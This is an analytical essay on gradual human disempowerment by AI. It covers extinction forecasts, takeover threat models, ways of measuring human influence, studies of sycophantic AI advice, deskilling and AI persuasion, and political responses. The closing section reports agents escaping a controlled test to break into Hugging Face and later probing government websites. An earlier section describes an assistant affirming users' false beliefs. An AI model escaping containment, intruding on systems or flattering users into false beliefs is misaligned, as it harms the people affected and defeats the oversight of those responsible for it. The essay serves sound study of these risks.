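Critch (2024), in *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, gave unusually specific dates. He put the chance of AGI by the end of 2029 at 80%, and then divided the risk of human extinction into two parts:

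- A 35% chance that people lose control of one of the first AGI systems. He placed 28 of those 35 percentage points before 2030, with everyone dead before 2040.
- A further 50% chance that people survive this but gradually hand control to AI. He placed 40 of those 50 points between 2030 and 2040, with the last people dying between 2040 and 2050.

Critch therefore thought humanity had about a 15% chance of surviving. His figures also imply about a 77% chance (50/65) of a fatal gradual handover if people got through the first danger.

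He expected the handover to follow the pattern of his production web, and industries that serve only people, such as healthcare and farming, to shrink. He also expected 1–10% of people to willingly tolerate this, some because they saw AI as a worthy successor to humanity. So his slow handover is partly deliberate, unlike the one Kulveit and colleagues describe.

The numbers are one person's judgement, based on his forecasting experience, not a model. A commenter on his post doubted that such a small group would get its way, since most economic and political power belongs to people who would strongly oppose extinction. If the process took years, AI could also help them see where it was heading.

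Other forecasts, also personal judgements, separate losing control from extinction. The distinction matters because people might still do most of the physical work after they had lost any realistic chance of regaining control. Mowshowitz quotes David Dalrymple, an AI researcher known as Davidad, who thought in early 2025 that an irrecoverable loss of control might be only 1 to 5 years away, but that extinction would take 10 to 20 years because robotics is hard. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, thought gradual disempowerment could take 5 to 10 years. Mowshowitz thought the point of no return could come sooner, and did not rule out that it had already passed.

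### Would a takeover settle matters first?

Another reader of Critch's post thought a faster catastrophe would interrupt any slow decline. AI capable of running an entire economy without people would also enable terrible weapons, and someone would probably use them, deliberately or by accident, long before the decline was complete. A military coup or a superintelligence seizing power could also come first.

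The objection becomes stronger the longer the decline is supposed to take. Suppose there is a fixed chance each year of some sudden event that decides humanity's future. The chance of getting through a long period without one is:

| Yearly chance of a sudden event | No event in 10 years | No event in 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 74% |
| 5% | 60% | 21% |
| 10% | 35% | 4% |

Someone who believes the yearly chance is 5% should therefore doubt that a 30-year decline would finish, but expect that a ten-year decline probably would. Nobody knows the real chance, and it might change. One participant in the discussion thought that building a self-improving AI would keep getting cheaper, until a small private data centre could do it within ten years, and later a home computer. If so, the yearly chance would rise unless governments could watch more and more computers.

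Critch agreed with the reader that if everyone died within ten years, a sudden loss of control would be the most likely cause. His 50% estimate covered cases in which that did not happen and the last people died as late as 2050. He was adding the two risks together, so a high estimate for one did not make the other unimportant.

Gradual disempowerment could matter most if AI improved slowly. A system could be good enough to replace most clerks and managers without being able to defeat an army or invent a new weapon. The yearly chance of a takeover might then stay low for decades while companies and governments kept delegating work to AI. Narayanan and Kapoor's slow timetable would therefore make a gradual process more likely to have time to finish.

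The answer could also depend on whether developers succeed in aligning AI. Mowshowitz calls the problem of surviving misalignment and catastrophic misuse "Phase 1". If people solve it, they enter "Phase 2", in which they must stay in control even though AI is better than they are at almost everything. Davidson is more hopeful about this phase because he expects aligned AI to warn leaders of disaster. If people had already solved alignment, a takeover by misaligned AI could not cut Phase 2 short, but a coup still could.

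Finally, delegation could make a sudden loss of control more likely. If an army consisted mostly of AI-controlled weapons, a general who wanted to overthrow the government might need only the passwords. Suppose automating the army raised the yearly chance of a successful coup from 1% to 5%. The chance of at least one successful coup over ten years would rise from about 10% to about 40%. The decisions to automate the army would have done much to cause the catastrophe, even if historians dated it to the day of the coup. Christiano's original account combined slow and sudden failure in a similar way.

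A superintelligence might also stop the decline, if it were aligned and the people directing it wanted ordinary people to regain their influence. How much influence ordinary people had already lost could affect who directed it.

### Can ten years be gradual?

Kulveit and colleagues use "gradual" to describe the size of the steps and how they happen, not how long the whole process takes.

Suppose people's influence fell by 90% over ten years, at a steady percentage rate. They would lose about 2% of what remained each month, which few people would notice amid the ordinary news. But they would lose about 21% over a year and about 60% over a four-year presidential term. A decline that seemed gradual from month to month could therefore be very fast for a government. If a law took four years to draft and pass, people would have lost more than half their influence between the start of that work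 and the law coming into force.

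## What do measurements show so far?

Measuring whether people's influence is falling by 2% a month, or at all, is harder than measuring wages or counting the firms that use AI, because influence depends on what would happen if people wanted something different. If a council accepts everything its planning software recommends, the councillors may have read each recommendation and agreed, or they may have stopped reading.

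### What researchers propose to measure

Kulveit and colleagues suggest separate indicators for each of the three systems they worry about:

- The economy: how many major company decisions AI mainly makes, how much money AI systems spend without supervision, and how wealth is shifting between industries that rely on AI and industries that rely on people.
- Culture: how much of the most popular content AI mainly creates, how common and how deep people's relationships with AI are, and how ideas spread as AI becomes more common.
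- The state: how complicated laws are, as a rough guide to whether people can still understand them, how much AI does in courts, policymaking and security, and whether democratic methods such as voting still change outcomes.

The most direct measure of influence on this list is whether voting still changes outcomes, and it is probably the hardest to collect. Most of the others measure how much AI systems do.

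Boudreaux named three simpler warning signs in an interview with RAND: how often people override AI's recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and whether an AI system handles one task or many. He is most interested in how these change over time.

Even a simple indicator can be ambiguous. Suppose a benefits officer reviews 1,000 AI recommendations a month and overrides only ones that are wrong. The share she overrides could fall because the AI has improved or because she has stopped checking carefully:

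| | At first | The AI improves | The officer stops checking carefully |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 100 | 20 | 100 |
| Wrong recommendations she overrides | 80 | 16 | 16 |
| Share of all recommendations she overrides | 8% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Share of errors she catches | 80% | 80% | 16% |

The forum post *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* describes a test that would separate the two cases. Her managers could slip in recommendations they know are wrong and count how many she catches. Out of 50, a careful officer would catch about 40 and a careless one about 8. One reader replied that people tend to plant the kinds of error they already expect. The test would also miss failures of the institution around her. She might spot a mistake but say nothing for fear of being held liable, or report it and wait months for anyone to act.

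The time she has for each case is easier to record. If her office raised her caseload from 40 to 400 a day, an eight-hour day would leave her 72 seconds for each one instead of 12 minutes. She would still have the authority to refuse any recommendation, but little time to use it.

### Using AI without losing influence

People can use AI heavily and keep their influence, or even gain some. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* gives the example of programmers who let AI write all their code, which many people would see as valuable help. If the programmers still decide what the software should do, and can tell whether it does it, they may have more influence than before. By contrast, an artist who wants to realise a particular vision, but types prompts into an image generator, may only be choosing among pictures she did not imagine.

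Boudreaux has noticed both effects in himself. He told RAND that AI lets him build apps and simulations he never thought he could make. But he writes down his own ideas before he asks AI anything, because he worries he will tend to accept whatever it gives him.

Surveys of AI adoption count both kinds of use the same way, so a rise in adoption is weak evidence that people are losing influence. Researchers could add interviews or test whether people can predict what the AI they rely on will do. They could also ask people whether they feel disempowered, but people who have been misled may not know it.

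### Attempts to put a number on influence

*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) compares several general measures of control against four requirements. A good measure should not depend on assumptions about which goals people are likely to have, and it should reflect steering rather than luck. Its lowest and highest values should mean something, and researchers should be able to use it to calculate how much control a person has lost.

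POWER, a measure Turner and colleagues introduced in 2021, is roughly how well someone could do on average across many possible goals. It requires an assumption about how likely each goal is. It is also a poor guide to relative disempowerment because it counts good fortune as control. A person who received a generous income whatever they did would have a high score without influencing anything.

Empowerment, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed in 2005, measures how much a person's actions can affect what happens next. In the simplest case, where each of N choices reliably leads to a different outcome, it is

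log₂ N

bits. A committee that can choose any of 50 sites for a hospital has about 5.6 bits. If an AI system narrows the list to two, the committee has 1 bit, so this measure detects AI control of the agenda. But it is 1 bit whether or not the shortlist includes the site that everyone wanted. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* illustrates a related problem with a remote control for the universe that has no labels on its buttons. Its owner could cause almost anything to happen, but could not choose what.

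Sahoo (2026), in *Memetic Capture*, proposes an index of human influence over culture. It combines four numbers:

index = w₁P + w₂S + w₃R + w₄D

P is the share of widely consumed culture created mainly by people. S is the share of decisions about distribution and promotion made by people. R reflects how much cultural contact people have with each other compared with how much they have with AI. D is how diverse AI-made and AI-selected culture is compared with what people produce. The weights add up to 1, and citizens' assemblies would help set them.

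The index depends heavily on those weights. Suppose P is 0.8, S is 0.2, R is 0.9 and D is 0.9. With equal weights, the index is 0.70, which sounds fairly healthy. If an assembly cared most about who selects what people see and gave S a weight of 0.7 and the others 0.1 each, the same society would score 0.40.

Sahoo also proposes that regulators step in if any of the four numbers falls by more than a set amount within 12 months. If that amount were 5 percentage points, a number that fell by 4 points a year would lose 40 points in a decade without triggering a review. A fixed minimum would catch such a slow decline, and Sahoo proposes one for diversity.

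### What people delegate to Claude

The best evidence on everyday use comes from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's AI assistant, Claude, from 12 to 19 December 2025. Sharma and McCain work at Anthropic, so they had a commercial reason to hope for reassuring results. Their co-authors, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, had already warned about the problem in the original paper on gradual disempowerment, which they helped to write.

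They looked for three ways in which a conversation could disempower the user:

- It could distort the user's beliefs, for example if Claude agreed that a family was secretly spying on him.
- It could replace the user's moral judgement, for example if Claude declared her partner "toxic" and told her to leave.
- It could replace the user's own actions, for example if Claude wrote his romantic messages and he sent them unchanged.

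Claude models rated each conversation on a scale from none to severe, which let the researchers study private conversations without reading them. More than 95% of the ratings in a test set were within one level of a person's rating.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. But Sharma and colleagues point out that at that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases daily. Moderate or severe cases made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but less than 1% of those about software, which accounted for around 40% of all use.

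These figures describe conversations that could disempower someone. The researchers also looked for signs that disempowerment had happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of regretted or inauthentic actions in 0.018%, which would be roughly 720 and 270 of 1.5 million conversations. Some users who had sent messages drafted by Claude said afterwards that "it wasn't me". Most users who had adopted false beliefs still held them, so asking people whether AI had disempowered them would miss many of the worst cases.

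The true rates could be higher or lower. Sharma and colleagues think their counts of actual harm are probably too low, because many people who regret following Claude's advice will never return to tell it so. But when cases are this rare, even small rating errors can greatly inflate the rates. If Claude had wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, false alarms would account for about two thirds of the 0.076%.

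Users often asked Claude to confirm their suspicions or tell them what to do, and they seldom pushed back. Claude more often agreed with beliefs they already had than invented false information. In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with a moderate or severe risk received a larger share of positive ratings than average. Such conversations also became more common in that set between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. Sharma and colleagues do not know why. Different people may have started sending ratings, or users may have come to trust AI more.

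Skeptics of gradual disempowerment would have predicted the low rates, and people who take it seriously would have predicted the high ratings. The ratings are better evidence of where things may be heading, because a company that trains its AI to please users could make the problem worse without meaning to. Davidson expected people who fell for harmful AI products to do visibly badly, which would teach others to avoid the products. The study neither confirms nor refutes his prediction, because these users gave their ratings before most of the consequences could have appeared.

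The study also measures something narrower than human influence. Sharma and colleagues count people as empowered if they see their situation accurately and act on their own values, even if they can do very little to change it. An unemployed man who understood perfectly that no company or party needed him would count as empowered. The study bears on the larger argument because workers who use AI may outcompete those who do not. If AI also shifts the values in their work, a growing share of what society produces could reflect values that nobody chose.

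### Do doctors lose skills when AI helps them?

In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel, and AI can mark suspicious areas on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced such a system, comparing only procedures done without AI. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on medical reasoning, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 procedures in the three months before the centres introduced AI. In the three months afterwards, the share fell to 22.4% of 648 procedures.

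A fall of 6 percentage points could matter a great deal to patients, but the study was not a randomised trial. The doctors may have seen different kinds of patients in the later months, or detection may vary with the season. The plausible range for the fall was also wide, from 1.6 to 10.5 points.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no lasting loss. They followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, done before they had AI, while they used it and after they gave it up. The table gives the share of procedures in which the doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres:

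| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors did better with AI. The apparent improvement in their later score, 36.3%, almost disappeared once the researchers allowed for differences between the doctors. Six of the 13 doctors found fewer growths at the end than at the start, five found more and two stayed about the same.

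Both results can be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some procedures when the researchers tested them without it, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may be temporary. The experienced Norwegians may also never have relied on AI enough to lose any skill, since it did not help them find more growths. Some doctors in the trial found its sound signal disturbing.

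The Norwegian trial is too small to exclude a modest loss. For experienced doctors, the odds of finding a growth were 7% lower after AI than before, but the data fit anything from a 24% fall to a 12% rise. Some of the less experienced doctors also did very few procedures in the last phase, and one did only 14.

Neither result is strong evidence for or against gradual disempowerment. Sceptics can accept that people get out of practice when a machine helps them, and both groups of hospitals still needed their doctors. Sharma and colleagues also do not count every lost skill as disempowerment. Someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has satellite navigation can still get where they want to go. A more informative study would follow doctors who had never worked without AI, because they would have no earlier skill to recover. Every doctor in the Norwegian trial had done at least 100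 colonoscopies before the trial began.

### Can AI out-argue people?

If AI took over much of the work of spreading ideas, it would have to be good at persuading people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested how persuasive AI is in four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with an AI system or a human persuader, typically for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. A comparison group chatted with AI about something unrelated to politics.

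The researchers tried hard to find people who could beat the AI at persuasion. They held a tournament with 1,154 contestants to find the most persuasive members of the public. They hired 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, let them choose the topics and paid them to prepare. After the debaters lost, most came back for about eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place. The researchers also hired professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers.

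| Persuader | Average change in agreement, compared with an unrelated chat |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI | About 13 points |

The AI's main advantage was speed. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI wrote 294 words in less than a second. When the researchers limited it to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. Persuaders who made more factual claims changed more minds, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. People were also very poor at telling when a persuader was making things up.

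In the fourth experiment, the AI and the canvassers asked people to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7.

Most of the effect on opinions wore off. Five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

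AI beat expert persuaders, at least in text, as supporters of the cultural argument would have predicted, but sceptics were largely right that people's opinions are hard to change for long. How often people have such conversations also matters. If each one left a lasting change of 1.9 points and the changes added up, ten would move someone by 19 points. But the changes might not add up, and AI arguing for the other side could cancel them out. The people in the experiments had also agreed to take part, whereas someone at home could close the chat.

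The experiments also do not show who would gain the influence. The researchers told the AI what to argue for, so it served people throughout. Hackenburg and colleagues expect that persuasive AI could favour large companies, campaigns and governments, or the AI developers who decide which positions their systems defend. If it were cheap and widely available, it could instead help small charities compete with richer rivals. None of these outcomes would mean that everyone loses control, though the first two would leave most people with less influence.

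### Income and politics

Labour's share of national income is the closest thing to an official indicator of gradual disempowerment, because it tracks how much of a country's income goes to people for their work. But in American businesses the share fell by several percentage points in the decade or so after 2000, long before firms could use today's AI. Economists have blamed trade, the growing power of large companies and the way statisticians measure income, among other causes. A further fall would therefore not by itself show that AI was responsible.

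A stable labour share would not settle the disagreement either, because both sides can expect little change for now. In Korinek and Suh's model, wages can rise for years before they collapse, and most executives still say that AI has not affected employment at their firms. The two sides would disagree about what happens once AI can do nearly all tasks in the economy. Supporters would then expect labour's share to fall steeply and stay low.

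Examples of AI use in politics are weak evidence about who makes the decisions. Sharma and colleagues mention a report that members of the British House of Commons appear to use AI to help write their speeches. A politician who does this might still decide for herself what to argue and how to vote. A more revealing measure would be how often she changed her position because of what the AI had written.

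Hackenburg and colleagues also cite reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations now use AI to hold text conversations with the public. A campaign that once needed hundreds of volunteers to talk to voters might need far fewer. Volunteers can quit if they dislike what a candidate does, so replacing them with AI would be a small example of people losing implicit control. To measure this loss, researchers would need to know how many volunteers campaigns had stopped recruiting and whether candidates listened less to those who remained.

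### What nobody counts

Moon and Boudreaux wrote in April 2026 that there were no widely accepted metrics for tracking the loss of human decision-making. No country appears to publish regular figures on any of the following:

- how often people override AI recommendations, or how long they spend on each one
- how many decisions AI effectively makes while a person only signs them
- how much money AI systems spend without anyone's approval
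- which options AI systems remove before people see them

Some organisations probably have part of this information already. A bank's software can easily record each time a loan officer rejects the AI's advice. But if banks define these overrides differently, or keep their records private, nobody can combine the records.

Some existing projects measure something related. The website *Tracking AI Influence* aims to gather figures on AI's role in the economy, culture and government, but that role can grow without people losing influence. *The AI Power Disparity Index* is a proposal to measure how power is shifting among the groups that develop AI or are affected by it. This could help show whether a few companies were gaining control, but not whether the people running them were losing control to AI.

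Moon and Boudreaux want researchers to add "agency evaluations" to the tests that AI systems already go through. Developers check whether a new system could help with a cyberattack, for example, but not how it affects human decision-making in the places that use it. The proposed evaluations would test whether a system reduces the number of people whose agreement matters, influences what they decide or limits the options they see. Boudreaux told RAND that he and his colleagues are developing "agency audits" for governments, companies and researchers to use.

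Options that the AI removed before people chose would be the hardest to count. An auditor could measure their effect by giving a second group the full list of options for a sample of past decisions and comparing their choices with the originals. If the second group often chose an option the AI had removed, the original decision-makers had less influence than it seemed from their votes. This would be practical for a choice among 50 hospital sites but much harder for a new law, because nobody could list every option.

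## Would a slow loss of control be recognised as a crisis?

Even good measurements of human influence would help only if someone noticed that people were losing it, enough others agreed that this was a crisis, and they then acted. Societies can agree that a problem is serious and still do very little about it. Doctors have warned for decades that overusing antibiotics breeds resistant bacteria, and few people dispute it, but the overuse continues.

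### Creeping crises

Crisis researchers usually define a crisis by three elements: a threat to a society's core values or to the systems that keep it alive, an urgent need to respond, and deep uncertainty about what is happening and what to do. Boin, Ekengren and Rhinard (2020), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, take this definition from earlier work and stress that it depends on perception. By this definition, a society has a crisis only once its leaders believe they face an urgent threat.

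A gradual loss of influence would lack urgency, though it would involve plenty of uncertainty and most people would probably accept that losing control of their society is a threat. Suppose a minister learns that people's influence over the economy is shrinking by 3% a year. Unlike delaying the response to a flood, waiting until after the next budget would do very little harm, and that would still be true a year later.

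Boin and colleagues call a threat of this kind a creeping crisis. It develops over a long time and in many places, and smaller incidents foreshadow it. Attention to it rises and falls, and the authorities do too little about it. Unlike the Cuban Missile Crisis, it may have no clear beginning or end.

AIDS killed Americans for years before their government treated it as a crisis. Boin and colleagues date the change to 1985, when the film star Rock Hudson died of the disease. In the Netherlands, experts had long warned that drug gangs were becoming more violent and corrupting public institutions. Politicians made the problem a priority only after an assassin killed the lawyer Derk Wiersum outside his Amsterdam home in September 2019. Both deaths made threats that experts already largely understood much harder for everyone else to ignore.

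People who notice a creeping crisis may still leave it alone, for several reasons that would apply to AI:

- Drawing attention to the problem invites questions about why they did not act earlier. A minister who approved the software that decides benefit claims has little reason to announce that nobody can overrule it.
- They may not know how to solve it, and politicians tend to avoid problems that have no obvious solution.
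- They may deal with a symptom, after which everyone loses interest. A government could ban one unfair hiring program while employers went on automating the rest of their recruitment.
- Many people may depend on whatever is causing the threat. It is hard to give up cheap antibiotics, and it would be much harder to give up AI that ran hospitals and paid pensions.

A slow threat at least gives the authorities time to act, but if they waste it, the delay can weaken their eventual response. Nobody can claim to be surprised by something that took twenty years, and arguing about who ignored the warnings reduces trust in the institutions that have to deal with the damage.

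Whether gradual disempowerment is a creeping crisis depends on whether the threat is real. Someone who expects voters to keep control of AI would say the subject gets little attention because it deserves little. Boin and colleagues explain how a society could neglect a serious threat, but societies also neglect threats that turn out to be minor.

### Why governments often wait for an event

In 1984 the political scientist John Kingdon argued that a problem usually needs a push before officials pay attention to it. He called one kind of push a focusing event, which could be a disaster, a powerful symbol or a policymaker's personal experience. Even then, policy is likely to change only if someone has a workable proposal ready and politicians are willing to adopt it.

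Another political scientist, Thomas Birkland, made the idea more precise, as DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021) explain in *During Disaster*. He defined focusing events as sudden, fairly rare events that cause harm or reveal that harm is possible, mainly to one area or group. The public and officials learn about them at almost the same time. A slow handover of decisions to AI might be harmful, but it would have none of the other features.

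Birkland (1998), in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, studied natural disasters and industrial accidents and found that most changed which issues dominated debate in their field. Groups often tried either to widen the issue afterwards or to contain it. For example, campaigners might present an accident involving AI as a warning about AI in general, while the company responsible might present it as a fault in one product.

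A focusing event does not guarantee a new policy. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill ended a long deadlock and led to America's Oil Pollution Act of 1990, but school shootings seldom change the law despite attracting enormous attention. DeLeo and colleagues also cite evidence that a single event rarely creates an opportunity for reform. Governments more often act after they have experienced the same problem repeatedly.

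Sudden disasters make reform easier partly because officials can avoid blame for them. If nobody could have foreseen a disaster, officials can put it down to chance and get on with fixing the rules. They couldn't use that excuse for a loss of control that took decades.

Slow problems can still reach the top of the agenda. DeLeo and colleagues argue that COVID-19 was not a focusing event in Birkland's sense, because experts had expected a pandemic and this one built up over weeks and harmed people all over the world. Yet it greatly changed what Congress and the newspapers discussed. Officials follow a new disease through indicators such as case counts, and a fast enough rise can force a government to pay attention, much as a disaster does. If unemployment doubled within a year, that might force governments to pay attention to AI in the same way. Governments already publish unemployment figures,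 but no country appears to publish how often its officials overrule AI.

### How a decline comes to seem normal

In 1995 the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly argued that each generation of scientists treated the fish stocks at the start of their careers as normal, so stocks could shrink for a century without any generation seeing the whole decline. He called this the shifting baseline. The same thing has happened to fishers in the Gulf of California. Old fishers had caught up to 25 times as many Gulf grouper on their best day as young fishers had on theirs, yet few young fishers realised that large fish had once been common. A civil servant who starts work in 2040 might likewise think it normal for software to draft every law.

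Baselines can shift much faster than once a generation. Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019), in *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, studied 2.18 billion tweets posted in the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016. They counted how many mentioned the weather in each county each week and compared the counts with local temperatures since 1981.

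People tweeted more about the weather when it was unusual for the place and time of year. But in counties where the same unusual cold had recurred for more than five years in a row, people no longer found it worth mentioning. The results suggest that people judge what is normal mainly by the weather of two to eight years ago, especially two to four years ago. Unusual heat seemed to become unremarkable even sooner, though Moore and colleagues had less data on it.

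People had stopped remarking on unusual temperatures, but the temperatures still made them less happy. The researchers also measured the mood of tweets that did not mention the weather, and found that unusual temperatures still made those tweets more negative after five to ten years.

The researchers then applied this moving standard to high-emissions climate projections. In these projections, the United States is far hotter by 2100 than it was in 1981–2010, but an average year is only slightly warmer than what people would have become used to, and about a quarter of years seem cooler than expected.

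This is strong evidence of what people find worth mentioning, but weaker evidence of what they believe. As Popular Science's *Like a boiling frog, humans quickly normalize extreme temperatures* points out, the study does not show whether people's views of climate change were affected. People also base those views on politics and what they think scientists agree on. Someone could stop tweeting about warm winters and still vote for a party that promised to cut emissions.

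A shifting baseline could hide a loss of influence. Suppose people's influence falls by 3% every year, and a government has promised an inquiry if it ever falls by 20%. Whether the inquiry happens depends on which earlier year officials use for comparison.

| Year | Influence left | Fall since five years earlier | Fall since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 86% | 14% | 14% |
| 8 | 78% | 14% | 22% |
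| 23 | 50% | 14% | 50% |
| 50 | 22% | 14% | 78% |

If officials always compare people's influence with its level five years earlier, they always see a fall of about 14% and never hold the inquiry. They hold it in year 8 if they compare each year with the start instead. By year 23, people have lost half their influence, but the five-year comparison still shows the same fall as it did in year 5.

Comparing with a fixed year works only if someone took a measurement in that year. If officials began measuring in year 10 and treated that as the start, the inquiry would come in year 18, after people had lost 42% of their original influence. The moving comparison fails only when the decline is slow, because any steady fall of more than about 4.4% a year would exceed 20% within five years. If people lost 90% of their influence in a decade, as they might on some of the faster forecasts, either method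 would trigger the inquiry in the first year.

How officials present the figures could also matter. In *Binary climate data heightens perceived impact of climate change*, Liu, Snell and colleagues told 799 people about an invented town with cold winters and a lake where people skated. Some saw a graph of the town's average winter temperature over 80 years, while others saw a record of whether the lake had frozen each year. The trends were equally strong in both, but people who saw the lake record rated the impact of climate change at 7.5 out of 10, compared with 6.6 for those who saw temperatures. The lake group also thought the town had warmed more, although only the other group had seen its temperatures.

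The published version, *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (2025), reports a difference in perceived impact of 0.40 standard deviations, which psychologists would usually call small to medium. The researchers repeated the result several times, including with real temperature and freezing records.

A second experiment, with 398 people, suggests a reason. The researchers made the trends in a lake record and in temperature data perfectly gradual. When asked whether the data contained a sudden change, 73% of those who saw the lake record said yes, as did 56% of those who saw temperatures. People who thought they saw a sudden change also rated the impact of climate change higher.

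A government could use this to make a loss of influence easier to see. For example, it might report each year, as a yes or no, whether the country's hospitals could treat their patients for a week without AI. A change from several years of yes to several years of no would probably worry people more than a gently falling line on a graph. But it might also convince them that they had lost control in one particular year, when nothing special had happened then. And a rating out of 10 doesn't show that someone would act, since nobody in these experiments had to give anything up.

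### Why AI could make the loss harder to see

The people in the study of tweets were still unhappy about the weather after they stopped mentioning it, but people who were losing influence to AI might not be unhappy. Benjamin Boudreaux told RAND that losing the ability to make decisions might feel like a convenience or a relief rather than a loss. He sometimes treats convenience as a warning sign when he uses AI himself. If incomes were also rising, a politician who said that something had gone badly wrong would have trouble finding voters who felt the same way. Some people might come to prefer leaving decisions to AI.

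Losing a job is much easier to notice than losing influence. If a government responded to mass unemployment by paying everyone a generous income, many people would reasonably regard the crisis as over, even though workers would still have lost the bargaining power that came with their jobs.

People may also depend on AI to tell them what is happening. Suppose a resident asks an AI assistant whether her councillors still make the town's decisions. The assistant searches the council's minutes, finds that the councillors voted on everything, and tells her yes. The minutes don't list the options that the planning software removed before the councillors met. The assistant has not tried to deceive her, but she is now less likely to look further.

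The same assistant could also read thirty years of minutes in an afternoon and report that councillors used to reject one proposal in five and now reject one in 200. By using old records to show what was normal a generation ago, AI could help people resist a shifting baseline. Much would depend on whether anyone asked and whether the assistant's developers had trained it to give unwelcome answers.

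### Would people fight back first?

Comparisons with fish and the weather leave out people's ability to work out what is happening to them, get angry and organise. Jedlička (2026) makes this objection in *Why do we need social singularity?* to both Kasirzadeh's accumulative scenario and the one by Kulveit and colleagues. He thinks both scenarios treat technology as the main driver of events and people as onlookers, so society slides towards disaster without serious opposition.

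His most specific complaint concerns feedback. In these scenarios, he argues, every loop makes the danger worse, as when automation pays for lobbying that allows more automation. But automation could also anger the people it replaced, who might vote for a party that restricted it. Jedlička describes several processes that could slow AI's spread or change its direction:

- Interpretation: people respond to what they believe is happening. If enough customers think that a healthy bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. Layoffs that the public blames on AI could similarly cause a backlash, even if the company had other reasons for them.
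- Organised conflict: English textile workers known as Luddites smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the early 1830s. Many of the workers AI threatens are highly skilled and may be better at organising. They could end up opposing a bloc of people whose livelihoods depend on AI.
- Different institutions: the European Union, China and the United States regulate AI in different ways, so it will probably spread through them at different speeds. That makes a single worldwide loss of control less likely.
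- Psychology: some people become attached to AI. In one experiment that Jedlička cites, children bonded within days with robots that could not speak. Other people push back when they feel that something is limiting their freedom. The two groups could come into political conflict.

Writers on AI often use "technological singularity" for a future point at which AI's progress abruptly transforms the world. Jedlička proposes a new term, "social singularity", for an abrupt change in society that happens because people expect the technological one. The change must redirect how people develop, use or govern AI, so an ordinary protest or a delayed law would not count. It could come years before the technology people were reacting to, and could even prevent that technology from arriving. A gradual process might then have a decisive moment, such as a revolution or a worldwide ban.

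Jedlička is right that these scenarios include little about resistance, but his point about feedback is a bit too strong. Kasirzadeh, for instance, allows for society to recover partly between shocks. Jedlička's historical examples also show how resistance can fail. He acknowledges that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, and British factories and farms still went on to mechanise.

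He also concedes that a failed revolt could strengthen the people in power and delay change for decades, and that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest broke out, seemingly without warning. He warns against assuming that societies will always correct themselves because they have done so before. His argument therefore mainly gives reason to doubt that the decline would be smooth, and much less reason to doubt that it would end badly.

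Resistance would be more likely to work early. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that AI-run security forces could hold off a revolution, a possibility that Jedlička thinks they treat too briefly. Workers could do a lot of damage by striking while companies still needed them, but very little once AI had replaced them. People who acted on expectation alone would act while they still had that power, which is the best reason to take the idea of a social singularity seriously. But early action requires people to agree about a danger before it has hurt them, and voters in several countries have failed to stop elected leaders from dismantling democracy one step at a time.

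### What people responded to in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, the agents had escaped a controlled test, and neither company knew at first.

The responses came within weeks. OpenAI said in August that it had paused some of its training for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. In September it paused training of its latest models after agents probed government websites, according to the Associated Press. Axios also reported that Senator Josh Hawley had opened an inquiry into the July attack. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection and competition law, confirmed in September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other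 AI companies, but Axios reported that this investigation began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack.

The attack fits Birkland's description of a focusing event fairly well, and the slow delegation of work does not:

| Feature | The July attack | Slow delegation |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden | Yes, it took a few days | No, it takes years |
| Rare | Yes | No, it happens every working day |
| Harm falls on one area or group | Yes, mainly one company | No, it is spread across society |
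| Public and officials learn of it together | Roughly, once the companies disclosed it | No, people come across it separately, if at all |

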